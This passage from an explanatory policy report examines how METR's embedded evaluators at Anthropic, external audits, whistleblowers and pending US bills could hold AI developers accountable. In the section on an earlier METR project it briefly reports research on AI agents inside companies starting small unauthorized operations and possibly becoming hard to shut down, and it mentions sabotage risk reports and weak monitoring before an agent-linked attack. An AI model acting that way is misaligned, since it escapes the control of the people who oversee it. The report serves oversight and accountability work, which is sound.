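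On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received workspace and company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but according to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish its conclusions, though perhaps without the evidence for them.

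Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names as evaluators the consultancy Accenture and the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Together that is about $400 million a year, or 40 times the budget of the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

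OpenAI made a similar promise in September and has since published principles for third-party assessments. But METR's audit of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower than the work of a long-term embedded team. In early December, it was unclear whether any outside team had started work at OpenAI on terms like those at Anthropic.

### What closer access has revealed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports for a year before its staff began working inside the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied, and from answers to its questions. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

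METR (2026) published a more critical review in May. It found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

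On 5 November, METR published a further assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

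METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's report with the private one. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

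An employee would have had trouble reporting this as a whistleblower, because a lawyer would struggle to call the public statement false. It matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR could criticise the statement anyway, since an evaluator with the right to publish doesn't need to show that anyone broke the law.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it described the important ones in general terms. This disclosure is much better than silent censorship, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, because only people with access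 to the private material can tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid something embarrassing.

### How independent can an evaluator be?

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out those that own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. It shares a building with some AI company staff, and acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges adds that METR has received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

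These ties create a risk of bias, but they don't show that METR has altered a finding. Its public criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that it hasn't. But in both of its critical 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded team wants to announce that a model is too dangerous to use.

Other evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Its joint investment with Anthropic could make outsiders less likely to see it as independent.

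Voluntary access gives the company power over the evaluator. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors represent the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes. Ending access publicly would embarrass Anthropic, but the company could instead quietly narrow what METR's team sees.

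An earlier METR project shows how this dependence can affect a report even when nobody loses access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. The companies provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation but couldn't yet make it hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

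The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw silently, so the public might never have learned that a fifth company had joined and left. A simple remedy would be to announce the participants at the start, so that a company can't leave without explaining itself.

Staffing is a more practical problem. METR has about 35 employees according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't follow every training run and meeting, so they have to choose what to examine, and a company that knows their priorities could keep a problem where they won't look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find. Apollo suggests that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators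 to confirm or refute, which would give a small team a manageable list and partly address Cotra's complaint that there is nothing standard to audit.

A company could still hide evidence. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect reviewers to read their messages may move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. But a company would need more people to cooperate to hide a skipped test from embedded evaluators, who can search internal systems and talk to engineers, than to hide it from a visiting auditor. Any of those people could expose the deception, so protecting employees who do makes the evaluators harder to fool.

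### Who would test and who could block a release?

Companies can withdraw access from auditors and embedded evaluators, but a law could prevent this. In November Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

Three bills now in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

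| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators embedded in the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing a model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
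| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

SAFE comes closest to the banking model, because a company couldn't dismiss evaluators who worked for the government. The evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which might have caught the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack. But the government would need many more experts than its small testing centre has. The centre also already faces questions about its independence from the White House, and evaluators under political pressure would be no more reliable than ones who depend on the company.

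MONITOR and FRONTIER would draw on private expertise, so the government wouldn't have to hire as many people. Their success would depend heavily on who chose and paid the verification organisations. If developers did, the organisations would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants to keep a client. A regulator could avoid this by assigning a verification organisation to each company and charging the company a fee.

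These bills could also give whistleblowers more to report. If a developer needed approval to release a model, an employee who knew that it had given the testers false results could help stop the release. SB 53 does not require developers to get the attorney general's approval before releasing a model.

None of this is imminent. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until mid-2028 to comply with most of it, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills House committees approved over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, had reached a full House vote.

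Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill that would also let the government block unsafe models, but would let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests. Their draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it could remove companies' duty to follow a framework, and Californian employees now rely on that duty when they report a breach.

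### How the three mechanisms compare

| | External audits | Embedded evaluators | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every promise within the audit's scope, usually by sample | Whatever the team has the access and time to examine | Anything an employee happens to see and recognises as wrong |
| Timing | Often once a year, so possibly after a release | During training and testing, as well as before release | Whenever someone decides to speak, sometimes early enough to stop a release |
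| Independence | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Weak if the company can withdraw access or redact evidence | Needs no invitation from the company, but the employee usually depends on it for a living |
| Cost | Fees, staff time and some risk of leaks | High, since skilled people must stay for months or years | Low for the company, but potentially ruinous for the employee |

The earlier enforcement example gives a rough idea of what an audit would add. Ten witnesses produced a 40% chance of at least one report, and the authority acted on 30% of reported breaches, so it punished 12% of all breaches. If an auditor also had an independent 20% chance of finding the breach and telling the authority, the chance that the authority hears about it would rise to 52%, and the chance of punishment to about 16%.

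An audit could help more by making employees' reports easier to prove. If the auditor found no breaches on its own, but its records let the authority act on 60% of employees' reports instead of 30%, the chance of punishment would rise to 24%. These numbers are made up, and a company that hid a breach from its auditor might also hide it from most of its staff. Still, the example is a reason to give the state access to audit records even when the auditor has found nothing wrong. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the full audit report, whereas under the White House accord the report goes to the company's board.

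Tips can make audits more effective. An auditor who samples 20 out of 100 checks will probably miss the one that managers skipped, but an engineer who knows which one it was can tell the auditor. And if managers give the auditor a convincing report of a test that never took place, someone who was supposed to run the test may be the only person able to contradict the report.

Embedded evaluators could investigate concerns that employees have raised but managers have not acted on. If an evaluator had heard the reported warning about weak monitoring at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, the evaluator could have checked the monitors and published the result without asking employees to risk their jobs by going public. The evaluator would take on some risk instead, because no American whistleblower law clearly protects outside evaluators from the companies they evaluate.

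Evaluators may be most useful where automation has left few employees to speak up. An embedded evaluator with the right to read the AI agents' logs could find a shortcut even if none of the executives who approved it reported it.
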